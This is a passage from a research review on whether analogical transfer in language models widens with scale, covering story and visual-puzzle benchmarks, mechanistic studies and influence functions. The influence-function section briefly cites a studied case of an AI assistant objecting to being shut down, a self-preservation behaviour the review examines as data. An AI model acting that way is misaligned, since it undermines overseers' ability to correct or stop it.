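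In *ARN*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2024) separated near analogies from far ones using short stories that crowdworkers had written to illustrate proverbs. In one, Johnny has too many projects and too little time, works as hard as he can, and gets a raise. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which uses the same stories, explains that analogous stories illustrate the same proverb, and near ones also share features such as the setting or the characters' goals. The wrong option can also be near or far, so the choice may be between a distant story with the right moral and a similar-looking story with the wrong one.

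That combination was the hardest for models, as Petersen and colleagues note in their review. GPT-4 approached human performance when the correct story was a near analogy. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often scored below chance on far analogies. With two options, a model that could not identify the relation would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that surface similarity led models to choose the wrong story.

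Khojasteh and colleagues had a language model restate each event in general terms before a separate program matched the stories. For instance, Johnny's many projects became "tasks workload" and "struggle". These restatements consistently improved performance, which suggests that part of the difficulty was describing the events abstractly enough to compare them.

Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, compare models of different sizes on the kind of story problem Lewis and Mitchell had used to test GPT-4. In one source story, a principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise a teacher's, and she burns down his office in revenge. In both candidate stories, a sailor attacks his captain's cabin, and the captain announces that he is taking a holiday while the crew stay on board. The announcement comes first and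 provokes the attack in only one of them. The two candidates are about equally similar to the source on the surface, so the solver has to attend to cause and effect to choose between them.

Llama 3.1 chose correctly 65.3% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 85.4% with 70 billion, while people scored 84.7%. When each model wrote hints for itself before answering, the scores rose to 74.7% and 91.5%. The hints raised the smaller model's score about half as much as the increase to 70 billion parameters did.

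These results show that larger models handle far stories better, but the test is weak. Its 18 problems date from 1993, so they may have been in the models' training data. Inani and colleagues also tried picking the candidate whose overall text representation, produced by BERT, was closer to the source's. This method got 78% right, more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama did without hints. A model may therefore need little grasp of causal order to do well.

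### Short and long stories

*AnaloBench* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of the stories instead of their surface distance. The researchers collected 340 very short stories, including the empty cup and the fallen tree, and told their writers to avoid shared words and topics. GPT-4 then expanded each story to about 10 and 30 sentences. Models had to pick the analogous story from four options, so guessing yields 25%.

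| Model | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 35.6% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 50.0% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 55.3% | 25.6% | 23.8% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |

Ye and colleagues concluded that scale helps with single sentences but brings minimal gains on longer stories. Their figures support this for 30-sentence stories but not for 10-sentence ones. Between 13 and 70 billion parameters, Tulu 2 gained 25.6 points on the 10-sentence stories, compared with 16.5 points on single sentences. Both smaller versions scored around chance on the 10-sentence stories, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted this gain.

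GPT-4's score of 60.7% suggests that language models could also handle 30-sentence stories. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because GPT-4 scored only 22.7% on the roughly 22 long items that human testers had solved. However, it scored 57.6% on a full set of long stories written by Claude, so its success did not depend on having written the stories itself.

Later models have done well on comparable material, as the Llama 3.1 and English proverb scores show, but those texts are short. AnaloBench's long stories test whether a model can find the relation among more detail. They don't test far transfer, because lengthening the stories doesn't move their topics further apart. Some human testers even found 30-sentence stories easier than 10-sentence ones because the extra detail cleared up ambiguities.

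### Finding an analogy and choosing a sound one

A multiple-choice question tests mapping but requires little retrieval, because the right story is one of a few options. Ye and colleagues required more retrieval by asking models to pick the 10 best analogues from a bank of 200 stories. With single-sentence stories, 42.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's top three choices were correct, compared with 10.2% of Claude 2's. With 10-sentence stories, GPT-4 Turbo fell to 6.5%, close to the 3.9% expected by chance. The bank of 30-sentence stories was about 110,000 tokens long, so trouble with long prompts may explain much of the failure on longer stories. But even with single sentences, finding the right story was much harder than recognising it among four.

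*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, published in 2026, extended Gick and Holyoak's experiment to cover retrieval, mapping and the choice between sources. In it, 199 business students and eight language models read two stories and then tried to solve a business problem. One story was the radiation problem with its solution, and the other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. The radiation story fitted a problem about supplying a factory, and the dolphin story fitted one about a trial of a personnel programme. Some participants were told that one of the stories could help, but not which one.

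The study measured recall, the share of cases with a suitable story in which the solver used it, and precision, the share of claimed analogies that were suitable. With a hint, the students had a recall of 20% to 40% and a precision of 70% to 75%. Models with a hint had a recall of about 100%, but most were less precise than the students. Models that reason at length before answering came close to the students' precision.

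Without a hint, recall was near zero for every model except Gemma 3, which had perfect recall. The students used the radiation story in only 3 of the 48 cases where it fitted and the dolphin story in 13 of 59. So the main finding, that models rarely miss a valid analogy, depends largely on telling them to look for one. Gick and Holyoak found the same weakness in people in 1980, and it appeared here even though the stories were in the same conversation. The measure relies on solvers reporting which story they used, and a model could use one without reporting it. But the models' rate of correct solutions also rose with the hint, from 10–50% to 60–80%.

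The reasoning models made a different kind of mistake from the others. For the personnel problem, some took the splitting of the beam to mean that each department needs its own training programme. The parallel is coherent but has nothing to do with survivorship bias. The study attributes such answers partly to a demand effect, in which a model treats the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy whether or not one fits. This combination of high recall and poor precision is a serious fault when a company is making a one-off decision, but it matters much less when a user can easily test each suggestion and discard the failures.

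Analogy tests are harder when the model has to retrieve the source of the analogy from its training. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models draw their analogies from a narrow set of domains, and that existing remedies widen the set only a little and often make the analogies worse.

*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports more success with a method that searches for distant domains. On a scale of distance between the problem and the analogy, Claude, GPT and Gemini scored 2.29, 3.08 and 3.37 when the prompt did not ask for another domain, and 6.99, 6.83 and 7.53 with the search method. Ratings of how much structure the analogies shared with the problem were similar in every condition. The models could evidently reach distant sources but did not by default, so measuring only one condition would be misleading.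 Language models did the rating, though they agreed with human judges on distance up to 88.6% of the time.

### Visual rule puzzles

ConceptARC and the first two sets of the ARC-AGI series present analogies without words. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule must still apply when the shapes, colours and positions change. ConceptARC groups its puzzles by concept, such as inside and outside, so that each relation appears in several forms. A few examples usually fit more than one rule, however, so a correct grid does not prove that the solver found the intended one.

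Researchers can test this by removing information that the intended rule needs. The University of Idaho's *NARC Inspector* (2026) reports results up to November 2026 on puzzles that combine a sequence of grids with a written clue. The model has to fill in a hidden grid. In one pattern, columns fill from left to right and then the leftmost one empties. This pattern has three clues. The first describes the columns literally, and the second describes a signal that spreads from west to east and then fades at the western edge. The third, which is the most distant analogy, describes a painter who covers a wall strip by strip, steps back, and sees that rain has washed away the first day's work.

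| Clue | Solved from the clue alone | Solved from clue and grids |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 7 of 11 models | 10 of 11 |
| Signal | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Painter | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

None of the 11 models solved the pattern from the grids alone. All of them solved it with the painter story, so each could map strips of paint onto columns when given both. When the researchers replaced the story with an alphabetical list of its key terms, nine models failed all three attempts. This is good evidence that those nine had been using the relations in the story and not just its vocabulary.

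In another puzzle, the clue says that blue and red are at war and drive green out of the middle ground, leaving a gap that red fills. Four models, however, solved this puzzle every time from the alphabetical list, so a right answer to it need not depend on the relations. Most of these results come from single attempts, and repeating a subset of puzzles changed about one in six of the verdicts that a model needed both the clue and the grids. The painter result is more persuasive than most because it holds across all 11 models.

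### What a test of broadening would need

To show that transfer broadens with scale, a study has to test models of several sizes on the same relation at several surface distances. Most of these studies lack at least one of those elements. ADAGE tests two series of five model sizes, but keeps every situation at roughly the same distance from its proverb. The painter puzzle has one pattern at three distances, but the models tested come from different families. OpenAI's original GPT-3 study covered a very wide range of sizes. Petersen and colleagues recount that its accuracy on word analogies from a US college entrance exam rose from about 30% at 125 million parameters to 65% at 175 billion when the prompt included examples. However, the study did not sort those questions by distance.

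Tests that compare distant domains are also hard to interpret when the items have no agreed relation. *A Nurse is Blue and Elephant is Rugby* (2024) asked models to match items across unrelated domains, such as occupations and colours, and compared their choices with the most common human ones. Llama's agreement with people fell from 24.3% at 7 billion parameters to 16.2% at 70 billion. This drop may not be evidence against broadening, because there is no correct colour for a nurse and the larger model may only have had less typical associations.

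Even simple pairs can involve several relations. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, asked which pair best matches Washington and the United States. By their measure of shared relations, the best match is Seoul and South Korea. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa and Canada, which they classify as merely the typical answer. But neither Washington nor Ottawa is its country's largest city, whereas Seoul is, so the model's answer is at least as defensible as theirs. If a benchmark does not specify which relations count, a larger model could score lower because it detects more of them.

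The three-alphabet experiment by Stevenson and colleagues came closest to a suitable design, but it covered few model sizes and only short distances. Researchers could build a better test from the ARN stories by rewriting each story at four or five measured distances while keeping its proverb, then running the set on all five sizes of Gemma 3 with the same reasoning effort. The test would also need comprehension questions for each story, to rule out poor language understanding as the cause of failure, and a similar-looking wrong option at every distance. If the gap in accuracy between near and far analogies narrowed with model size, in odds as well as in percentage points, that would be direct evidence that the relative radius widens.

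## How transformers learn and represent shared relations

Benchmark scores measure how often a model finds an analogy but give little evidence of how it does so. Of two models with the same score, one may represent a relation independently of the wording, while the other relies on cues that happen to work on that test. The first would be more likely to keep finding analogies as surface distance grows. To look for such representations, some researchers train small models from scratch, so that they know everything the models have seen. Others examine the internal activity of models already trained on ordinary text.

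Nearly all of this work studies transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and then updates it in a series of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another.

### Learning an analogy from scratch

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on an invented world with two sets of entities. For every ordered pair in the first set, they drew a relation label at random, and they gave the same label to the corresponding pair in the second set. The two sets therefore have no entities in common but have identical relational structure, like a very simplified solar system and atom. The models learned three kinds of fact:

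| Kind of fact | What the model sees | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Single relation | An entity and a relation | The related entity |
| Two-step relation | An entity and two relations | The entity reached after both steps |
| Correspondence | An entity and a "counterpart" symbol | Its counterpart in the other set |

The researchers withheld some of the two-step facts and correspondences from training, usually 10% of each, and tested the model on them. To predict a withheld correspondence, the model has to find the entity in the second set whose relations to its neighbours match those of the given entity. The test prompt contains none of these relations, so the model has to use what it learned about them in training.

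The models consistently memorised the training facts first, then learned to combine familiar relations in new ways, and only later predicted the withheld correspondences.

This last ability was also the most fragile. It never appeared when the researchers withheld 90% of the correspondences or used only 100 relation labels. With 1,000 labels, the model learned the analogy and later lost it. Removing many single-relation facts also prevented the analogy, although the model could still combine two relations (composition). Strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's internal numbers small, had the same effect, but a moderate amount made the analogy appear sooner.

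By default, the task has 10,000 relation labels and only 90 ordered pairs in each set, so almost every label used belongs to just one pair per set and identifies that pair. Both sets also use exactly the same labels. In ordinary language, by contrast, a relation such as "causes" holds between many pairs, and distant domains often express it in different words. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not capture the distance between domains. The task can help explain how a model comes to match relational structure, but it cannot measure a transfer radius.

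### Aligned embeddings and a constant step

During training, the embeddings of the two sets move into matching arrangements, so that the vector from an entity to its counterpart is roughly the same for every pair. When the counterpart symbol follows an entity, an attention head in the trained model copies the entity's information to the symbol's position, where the model adds it to the symbol's vector. The result is $e_t \approx e_s + f$, where $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the embeddings of the source entity and its counterpart, and $f$ is the symbol's vector.

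Minegishi and colleagues track the alignment with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the embeddings of counterparts, so it falls as those embeddings move closer together.

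For example, suppose a model places the sun at (0, 0), the planet at (0, 2), the nucleus at (1, 0) and the electron at (1, 2). The sun is one unit from the nucleus, and the planet is one unit from the electron, so the energy is 1² + 1² = 2, counting each pair once. Adding the vector (1, 0) takes the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. If the nucleus and the electron swap places, each squared distance rises to 5 and the energy rises to 10, and no single vector connects both pairs.

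Low energy alone does not prove that a constant step exists, since energy would also fall if all the embeddings shrank towards one point. Minegishi and colleagues therefore also measured whether the step from each entity to its counterpart pointed in the same direction as $f$. This agreement rose with accuracy, whereas energy fell mostly before accuracy improved. When the model with 1,000 labels lost the analogy, its energy rose again.

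The team found a similar pattern in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a pretrained Google model. The prompt stated that item 1 has relation *a* to item 2 and relation *b* to item 3, that item 6 has relation *a* to item 4 and relation *b* to item 7, and that item 1 corresponds to item 6. The task was to identify the item that corresponds to item 3, which is item 7. In both models, the energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. So a trained model can form the alignment while it processes a prompt.

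This ability depended heavily on the format. The smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 74% when each item had a letter and angle brackets around its number, but only 9% when the prompt used bare numbers. The evidence about mechanism is mostly correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues point out, because they did not change the alignment directly to see whether the answers changed.

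### Larger models under the same training settings

Minegishi and colleagues also trained models of different widths, where width is the number of values in each embedding. Models of width 64 almost never learned the analogy. Models of width 128 and 256 were more likely to learn it, but increasing the width to 512 made the analogy harder to learn. Composition, by contrast, improved steadily with size.

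These results do not show that transfer gets worse beyond a certain size. Models with more layers also did badly at first, and a four-layer model's embeddings showed little of the alignment found in the one-layer model. But the deeper models reached high accuracy when the researchers tried other learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each training step. The paper reports no such search for the model of width 512, so an unsuitable learning rate may explain that model's difficulty too. The amount of training data also stayed fixed as the models grew, whereas developers usually increase data along with model size.

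The test may also have been very small. The default settings give ten correspondences, so withholding 10% leaves one test item per run, and each result averages three runs. A model could in principle find a single missing counterpart by elimination, but that would not explain why accuracy fell steadily as the team randomised more of the labels in the second set.

The sweep therefore does not establish how scale affects analogy in well-tuned models. It does show that the same increase in model size can affect composition and analogy differently, so steady progress on one is a weak basis for forecasting the other.

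### Learning similarity before facts

The order in which a model learns things can also determine whether a fact transfers. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied a simple kind of analogy in which two things share one property and the model has to infer that they share another. In one example, a model learns that chairs and sofas are used for resting and that sofas are furniture, and is then tested on whether it concludes that chairs are furniture. This requires less than analogy in Gentner's sense, because it needs only one shared property, not a matching system of relations.

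One proposed explanation for analogical transfer is that training gives similar things similar internal representations. For example, the model has to answer "resting" for both chairs and sofas, which pushes their representations together. If it then learns that sofas are furniture, it attaches this fact to a representation that chairs largely share, so the fact carries over to chairs.

Now suppose the model first learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture. Nothing yet connects chairs with sofas. When the model later learns that sofas are for resting, it can store this as a separate fact and leave its representations of chairs and sofas far apart. It has then learned all three facts but cannot conclude that chairs are furniture.

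Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified one-layer transformer. Learning everything together or learning the similarity first leads to perfect transfer, but learning the similarity last leaves the model at chance. The proof assumes that the layer that forms the representations stops changing after the first phase, which makes the failure less surprising. But GPT-2 failed too, even though all of its layers kept learning. The table shows how often each model drew the right conclusion.

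| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The last three models were already pretrained, and the facts were true and written in ordinary English. Some of their success may therefore come from what they had learned about furniture beforehand, which could explain why they did much better than GPT-2 when the similarity came last.

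The two Qwen models scored within three points of each other in every condition, although one has more than five times as many parameters. They belong to different generations, so size is not the only difference, but the larger model showed no sign in these scores of depending less on training order.

The evidence that similar representations cause the transfer is weaker for the 8-billion-parameter model. The usual measure of similarity did not separate the three conditions well, so Xu and colleagues switched to one that used only the top 20% of certain activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt) and then found the expected pattern. Changing the measure may have been reasonable, but it gave them a second chance to find that pattern.

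A language model usually encounters similarities first, because pretraining exposes it to a huge number of shared properties before fine-tuning adds a smaller set of facts or habits. If the theory holds for large models, a lesson from fine-tuning should spread most easily to things the model already represents as similar. That would help developers generalise a safety lesson, but it would also make a harmful one harder to contain.

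Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to two-step inference. A model may learn that A leads to B and that B leads to C, yet fail to connect A with C, because its representation of A is unrelated to the one it uses when B is the starting point. GPT-2 made the connection 99.7% of the time when training also included trivial facts linking B to itself, and never without them. Minegishi and colleagues found that models learn composition early and easily, which seems to conflict with this result, but their models had usually seen 90% of the two-step facts during training, while GPT-2 had seen none.

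### What pretrained models encode and what they apply

Researchers can't control what a large pretrained model has already learned, so they rely on two other methods. One is probing, in which they train a small classifier to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether two stories are analogous. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information in a readable form, but not that the model uses it.

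In patching, researchers replace some of a model's activations and see whether its answer changes as expected. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed its internal representation of Texas and activated the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state. Patching cannot rule out other routes to the same answer, and the researchers also found an active shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

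In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used both methods on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell". They tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To isolate the analogy, they dropped items if the model did not know the underlying facts or could guess the answer without the first pair.

They first blocked attention from the end of the prompt to earlier words. Blocking attention to "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers hurt performance, while blocking attention to "*Persuasion*" had little effect. The model seems to have extracted the relevant information from the first pair by the time it processes "Jane Austen".

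The researchers then copied activations into a new prompt that led the model to describe them in words. Information about the individual people and books was present whether or not the model got the analogy right, but information about the relation "author of" was much weaker when it got the analogy wrong.

Two further experiments tested whether a stronger relation would fix the errors. In one, Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. In the other, they took the analogies the model still got wrong and copied the activations for the second item (such as "Jane Austen") onto the word "as", which links the two halves.

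| Model | Total errors fixed | Fixed by a new first pair | Share of the remaining errors fixed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |

The first step changed only the prompt, so the 38.4% is not an effect of patching. Lee and colleagues infer that the models sometimes encode a relation and then fail to apply it to the new case. They contrast this with people, who usually apply a relation fairly easily once they have identified it. The patching results support this inference, but they probably overstate how much of the problem patching can fix, because Lee and colleagues reported the best of many layer combinations. These experiments also covered only three relations.

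In the model's middle layers, from 20 to 30, a probe also distinguished analogous stories from misleading ones with an average accuracy of 82.9%. This may not mean that the model represents the analogy, because the misleading stories shared many nouns with the source story and the analogous ones shared few. A probe that had only learned to reject stories with many shared nouns could also have done well. A better test would include analogous stories that share many nouns with the source.

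*When Models Know More Than They Say* has a similar problem. It compares probes with the models' own answers on two tasks: finding stories that illustrate the same proverb, and finding rhetorically parallel lines in Augustine's Latin sermons. The scores below measure how well each method ranked the candidates, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
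| Llama 3 1B, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The sermon scores suggest that Llama has information about parallel lines that it doesn't use. But ranking the lines by their distance from the given one scored 0.98, better than the probe. Parallel lines tend to be near each other, and the probe may have picked up their positions from the model's activations. The prompts listed the lines in random order to remove this cue, so the two methods did not have the same information.

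The story scores provide little evidence about the effect of scale. When asked directly, the two Llama models ranked an analogous story above a non-analogous one 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. The larger model did no better than the smaller one, but neither could do the task in this format. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 clearly could, but they differ from the Llama models in much more than size.

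### Attention heads that track roles

The most detailed evidence of an abstract representation comes from a simple relation, sameness. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat dog cat" and "tree pen tree", for instance, "cup moon" should continue with "cup". They chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on associations between them. The model was right 95% of the time.

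Their patching experiment separates a word from its role. "Cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", but "cat" has role A in the first and role B in the second. If copying the activations at that last word from one prompt to the other makes the model follow the other pattern, the activations must carry the role, because the word is the same in both. Yang and colleagues used this method to find three groups of attention heads:

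- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, convert words into roles by comparing them with their neighbours.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has that role in the current sequence.

The model depended on these heads. When the researchers switched off the most important ones in any group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The patching and switching-off tests used only 20 prompts each, but the contrast was large.

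The roles were not fully abstract, because the activations of the first two groups also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter. It would also fit the benchmark results in which performance declines gradually with surface distance. However, sameness is an unusually easy relation, and a model that has heads for it may not represent causation or betrayal as abstractly.

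The same team later tested 13 models from four families and found similar mechanisms in three of the families. The exception was GPT-2, the oldest family, which often answered incorrectly and rarely developed symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 was also trained on much more limited data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data directly. They trained small models from scratch on the same ABA and ABB patterns and then altered the internal representation of a word's role. They measured how often this changed the model's answer to the one the other pattern required (the flip rate). A high flip rate means the model relies on an abstract role.

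| What they varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | Close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (100-token vocabulary) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens always in one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last row shows that an ordinary test can fail to detect memorization. Even when every token always had the same role, models scored near the maximum on new sequences of the familiar kind, because they could solve the task by remembering which tokens were A and which were B. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, such models failed if they had a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed if they had one of 10,000.

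Diversity also affected how soon the abstract solution appeared. Models with small vocabularies first learned to answer correctly without it, but some developed it after much longer training. A plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, so a transformer is not essential.

Li and Webb did not test different model sizes, but their results are relevant to scale if scale includes the amount of training data. If larger training sets improve transfer mainly by showing each relation in more settings, forecasts should account for the variety of the data as well as its volume. The thresholds in these experiments are tiny compared with the vocabulary of an ordinary language model, so common relations have probably already passed them, though a relation that appears in only one specialised field may not have. By the same reasoning, removing a dangerous subject from the training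 data would do little to weaken relations that also appear in many harmless subjects.

### Features shared across languages

The clearest report that larger models reuse more of their internal representations across contexts is about languages. In March 2025, Anthropic reported asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features (patterns of internal activity that often stand for a recognisable concept) were active in all three languages. Features for smallness and oppositeness activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

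We would expect this if larger models' representations of meaning depended less on particular words. It is indirect evidence about analogical transfer, though, because the question means the same thing in each language. An analogy between an army and a beam of radiation also requires the model to connect different objects and purposes. Training data contain dictionaries and translated texts that link languages directly, but probably far fewer texts that explain the parallels between distant fields.

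*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that they formed shared representations even when no language dominated the data. The sharing therefore does not depend on English dominating the training data and other languages borrowing from it. Whether a training text in one language affects answers in another is a separate question.

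The method for finding features has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues study Claude 3.5 Haiku through a more readable replacement model with 30 million features that imperfectly reproduces the original. They get a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say their published cases prove that a mechanism exists but are not a representative sample. Features the replacement model misses could be more or less widely shared than the ones it finds.

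The comparison between languages also involves only two models, which may differ in their training as well as their size. Most of the other studies of pretrained models do not test the effect of size. Lee and colleagues used three models from different developers, and the detailed study of symbol-like heads used one. Minegishi and colleagues examined two sizes of Gemma 2 but mainly found that both showed the same pattern. There is good evidence that models of several sizes can represent some relations abstractly, but very little evidence on whether those representations cover more distant domains as models grow.

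## How far the effect of training examples reaches

Two methods link what a model has learned to its training data, which studies of the model's internal activity seldom do. Influence estimation searches the training data for text that made a given answer more likely. Tests of out-of-context reasoning add chosen facts to a model's training and check what conclusions it can later draw from them. If transfer broadens with scale, larger models' answers should depend more on text that looks unlike the question, and larger models should draw conclusions that lie further from the facts they were trained on.

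### Estimating the influence of one text

The direct way to measure a text's effect is to train the model again without it, but that takes a whole training run for every text. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $f$ is usually the log probability that the model assigns to an answer, and $\nabla f$ lists how much $f$ would change if each parameter rose slightly. $\nabla L(z)$ does the same for the model's error on the training text $z$. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A text has high influence if learning it would shift the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely while doing little harm to the model's other predictions.

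For example, suppose a model has one parameter. Raising it by one unit increases the log probability of the answer by 2 and reduces the error on the text by 0.5. If $H$ is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25. If the other training data constrained the parameter less, so that $H$ were 1, the influence would be 1.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this method to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their scores are approximate for several reasons. The formula assumes that training continued until no small change to the parameters would reduce the error, but developers usually stop earlier. The team therefore used a modified version that estimates how training on a text would change a model if it had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. For the largest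 model, $H$ would have about 52 billion rows and columns, so they replaced it with a much simpler matrix. They also ignored the attention heads and searched only part of the training data, typically 10 million passages or more.

The estimate also describes only small changes to a finished model, so it can miss cases in which training reorganises the model's representations. In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, for example, the embeddings of two domains moved into matching arrangements during training. If far transfer depends on such changes, influence scores could understate it.

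### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts changed with model size. The table lists some of the examples they chose.

| Answer to explain | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | News article about a government with no right "to continue existing" | Novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay |
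| An AI assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | Comment containing "a race to the bottom", a phrase in the answer | Article on designing the objectives of an AI agent |
| Solution to a sum about selling hair clips | Court case about clips on an elevator cable | Worked puzzle about average numbers of friends |
| Search algorithm with its variable names replaced by letters | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language, with ordinary names |

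A comic answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada gave a similar result. All of the smallest model's top 50 texts contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

These results suggest that larger models learn from text that shares less wording with the question, but they are weaker evidence of analogical transfer. An article about designing AI agents has the same topic as a question about an AI's design, and a shared topic is still a surface similarity. The search algorithm is better evidence, because the two programs have the same structure but few names in common. A story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, which was among the top texts for the shutdown answer, is also better evidence. But Grosse and colleagues chose these examples for illustration, and the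 algorithm ranked only third after they had filtered the results. They also did not measure how different each text was from the query.

Another problem is that the smallest model's text has the higher score in all five comparisons that include published scores. For instance, the comment about a race to the bottom scores 0.681, while the article about AI agents scores 0.126. Each list ranks texts within one model, so a thematic text could reach the top of the largest model's list because texts with shared words had lost influence, even if its own influence had not grown. The lists are therefore evidence that the relative transfer radius widens, but they do not show whether the absolute radius does.

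Influence also depended on the order of phrases. Text had a significant effect only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer, and reversing the order cut the influence to nearly zero. A passage can therefore share its subject and most of its words with a query and still have almost no effect. Increasing model size did not remove this limit in the models tested.

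### English text and questions in other languages

Translating a query changes nearly all its words but keeps its meaning. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same texts on the translated queries. The texts had almost no influence in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence grew with model size. This fits Anthropic's later finding that a larger model shared more of its internal features between languages.

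However, the team picked the ten most influential texts separately for each model. The smallest model's texts ranked highly mostly because they shared English words with the query, so they were bound to lose influence once those words were gone. A fairer comparison would have used the same thematic texts at every model size.

The mixture of languages in the training data can also make a large difference. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on facts about when and where people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages that shared only names, places and dates. The models recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language used to teach them, but between 40% and 100% in the other language.

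Facts transferred between languages only when a model had formed similar representations of the same fact in both. Models tended to keep the languages separate when the language of a text was easy to recognise and helped predict the answer, as it would if Spanish text mentioned mostly Spanish cities. When Blum and colleagues made each answer equally common in both languages, transfer improved even when no fact was stated in both.

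Model size cannot explain that improvement. A large model might still transfer facts better than a small one trained on the same mixture, but anyone comparing models with different training data could easily confuse the effect of size with the effect of the data.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Two studies from 2026 retrained small models to test whether text with high influence scores really affects what a model learns. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every sentence they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full data and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences had probably taught it, and a good influence score should rank them highly.

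The scores passed this test on average, but results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences showed the pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. For facts, the figure never exceeded 35%.

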